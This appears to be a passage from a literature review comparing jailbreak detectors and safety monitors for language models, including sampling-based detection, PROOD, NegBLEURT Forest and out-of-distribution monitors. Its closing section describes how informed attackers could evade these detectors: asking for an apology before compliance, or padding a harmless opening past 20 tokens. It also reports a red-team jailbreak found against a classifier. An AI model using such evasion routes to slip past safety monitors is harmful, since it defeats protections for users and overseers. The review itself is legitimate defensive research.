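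Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled between one and five answers per prompt from four small models. They counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any of its answers was harmful. Sampling more answers revealed more successful jailbreaks, but most of the gain came from the first few samples. They recommend sampling about three answers per prompt.

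That advice depends on how often the model fails. If each answer independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, at least one of three answers will be harmful 66% of the time, and at least one of five 83% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the figures are only 3% and 5%.

Angell and colleagues show how much harmful behavior a small sample of answers can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, they got at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

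Sampling more answers also gives an unreliable judge more chances to mislabel one. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times. Every request appeared to succeed at least once when they checked the answers for refusal phrases, compared with 50% of requests when they used the language-model judge. Luo and Gowda labelled their answers with simple rules for refusals and harmful content, so some of the extra successes they found may be labelling errors.

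They also compared two detectors. The first learns from labelled answers which words and phrases are typical of successful jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.70 on the weakest model, distilgpt2, and 0.67 on Gemma. About 2% of Gemma's cases were harmful, and the detector's average precision on Gemma was 0.05, so nearly all its alarms would be false.

This detector mostly learned to recognise instructions. Its strongest signs of a jailbreak included "start by" and "here are", and none of the top 50 signs referred explicitly to harm. It flagged one refusal because the model had added "here are some resources". However, only 3 of 16 successful jailbreaks of distilgpt2 contained any of four such phrases.

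The other detector, a simplified NegBLEURT method with an isolation forest, looked for inconsistency between answers. It caught more jailbreaks but raised many false alarms, because harmless answers also vary.

Luo and Gowda tested whether the word-based detector transfers between models, but not whether either detector transfers between kinds of attack. The word-based detector, trained on answers from a small Qwen model, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on a larger Qwen model but only 0.52 on Gemma. The Gemma figure is especially uncertain because the test included only about four successful jailbreaks.

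### Scoring the prompt and answer together

Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, joins the embeddings of the prompt and the answer into one vector. The method starts from a short description of what to detect, such as "harmful or illegal". The language model LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, and answers them all. PROOD then fits one bell-shaped distribution to each group and scores a new pair $Z$ by

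$$\Lambda(Z) = \ln \frac{p_+(Z)}{p_-(Z)},$$

where $p_+$ is the probability density for pairs that fit the description and $p_-$ the density for the rest. Although Tint calls this OOD detection, PROOD learns from examples of both groups and is not strictly an outlier detector.

Four hundred examples are far too few to estimate more than 8 million variances and covariances, so PROOD keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and answer. A version with all the covariances had an F1 score of 0.

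PROOD updates its score after each token of the answer. It flags the pair if the estimated probability of a match rises above 99% and accepts it if the probability falls below 1%. If neither has happened after 20 tokens, it accepts the pair.

The table gives F1 scores on OR-Bench, AdvBench and TrustLLM. Ganguly and colleagues also used the first two to test T3. TrustLLM is a set of questions, such as what today's weather is, that a model can't answer without outside tools. COOD is an earlier detector that uses only the prompt. The third row appears to show the results of applying COOD's scoring rule to prompts and answers together.

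| Method | TrustLLM | OR-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| COOD, prompt only | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
| COOD's rule, prompt and answer | 0.958 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4 as the judge | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |

If that reading is right, adding the model's answer raised F1 by 0.015 to 0.051. Tint did not measure this benefit directly by testing PROOD on prompts alone. OR-Bench is the fairest comparison because its toxic and harmless prompts come from the same benchmark. For AdvBench, the harmless prompts came from another collection, so PROOD may have partly been telling the collections apart.

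PROOD's AUROC on AdvBench was 0.979, compared with a published 0.821 for COOD. But COOD's published AUROC is inconsistent with its published FPR@95 of 0.078, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.88. COOD may therefore have performed better against PROOD than its published AUROC indicates.

### Adding outlier scores to a safety classifier

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a classifier on safe and unsafe conversations but left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. To support the classifier, they added two outlier scores for the whole conversation. One was the Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's hidden layer, and the other measured how unpredictable the text was.

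At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the outlier scores raised the detection rate for jailbreaks from 46% to 70%. The average over all seven types of failure rose from 39% to 46%. Some of these failures are bad answers to ordinary prompts, such as extreme flattery, so a detector that used only the prompt could not catch them.

The extra detections came with many false alarms on unfamiliar text. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the system flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the rate to 7.6%, but developers can make such corrections only for kinds of harmless text they know about.

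### Costs and informed attackers

NegBLEURT Forest needs a complete answer before it can select a sentence, so the service must either hold the answer back or risk showing the user something harmful. It then runs about 50 comparisons and fits a new forest. Sleem and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes extra time and computing power. Sampling three answers also roughly triples the generation work, although a live filter only has to check the answer it is about to send.

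PROOD takes less computation because it decides within 20 tokens, and the service can use those tokens if it accepts the prompt. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that trained classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38%.

These detectors also depend on how a particular model responds. Halving NegBLEURT Forest's set of refusals lowered its F1 on Llama 2 from 0.87 to 0.76. In Larsen's tests, 14.4% of Gemma 3's answers fell between refusal and full compliance, giving limited information with warnings, compared with 6.5% of Qwen 3's. A developer who changes the chatbot may therefore need new reference refusals for NegBLEURT Forest or new example answers for PROOD.

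None of the three studies, by Sleem and colleagues, Luo and Gowda, and Tint, tested an attacker who knew about the detector. NegBLEURT Forest keeps the sentence that sounds most like a refusal, so an attacker could ask the model to include an apology before complying. Against PROOD, an attacker could ask for a harmless opening longer than 20 tokens, though the prompt itself might still reveal the attack.

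Developers can test such detectors by paying people to try to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a trained classifier that judges each answer in the context of its prompt. Testers looked for a single jailbreak strategy that would produce detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and found one after 100 hours.
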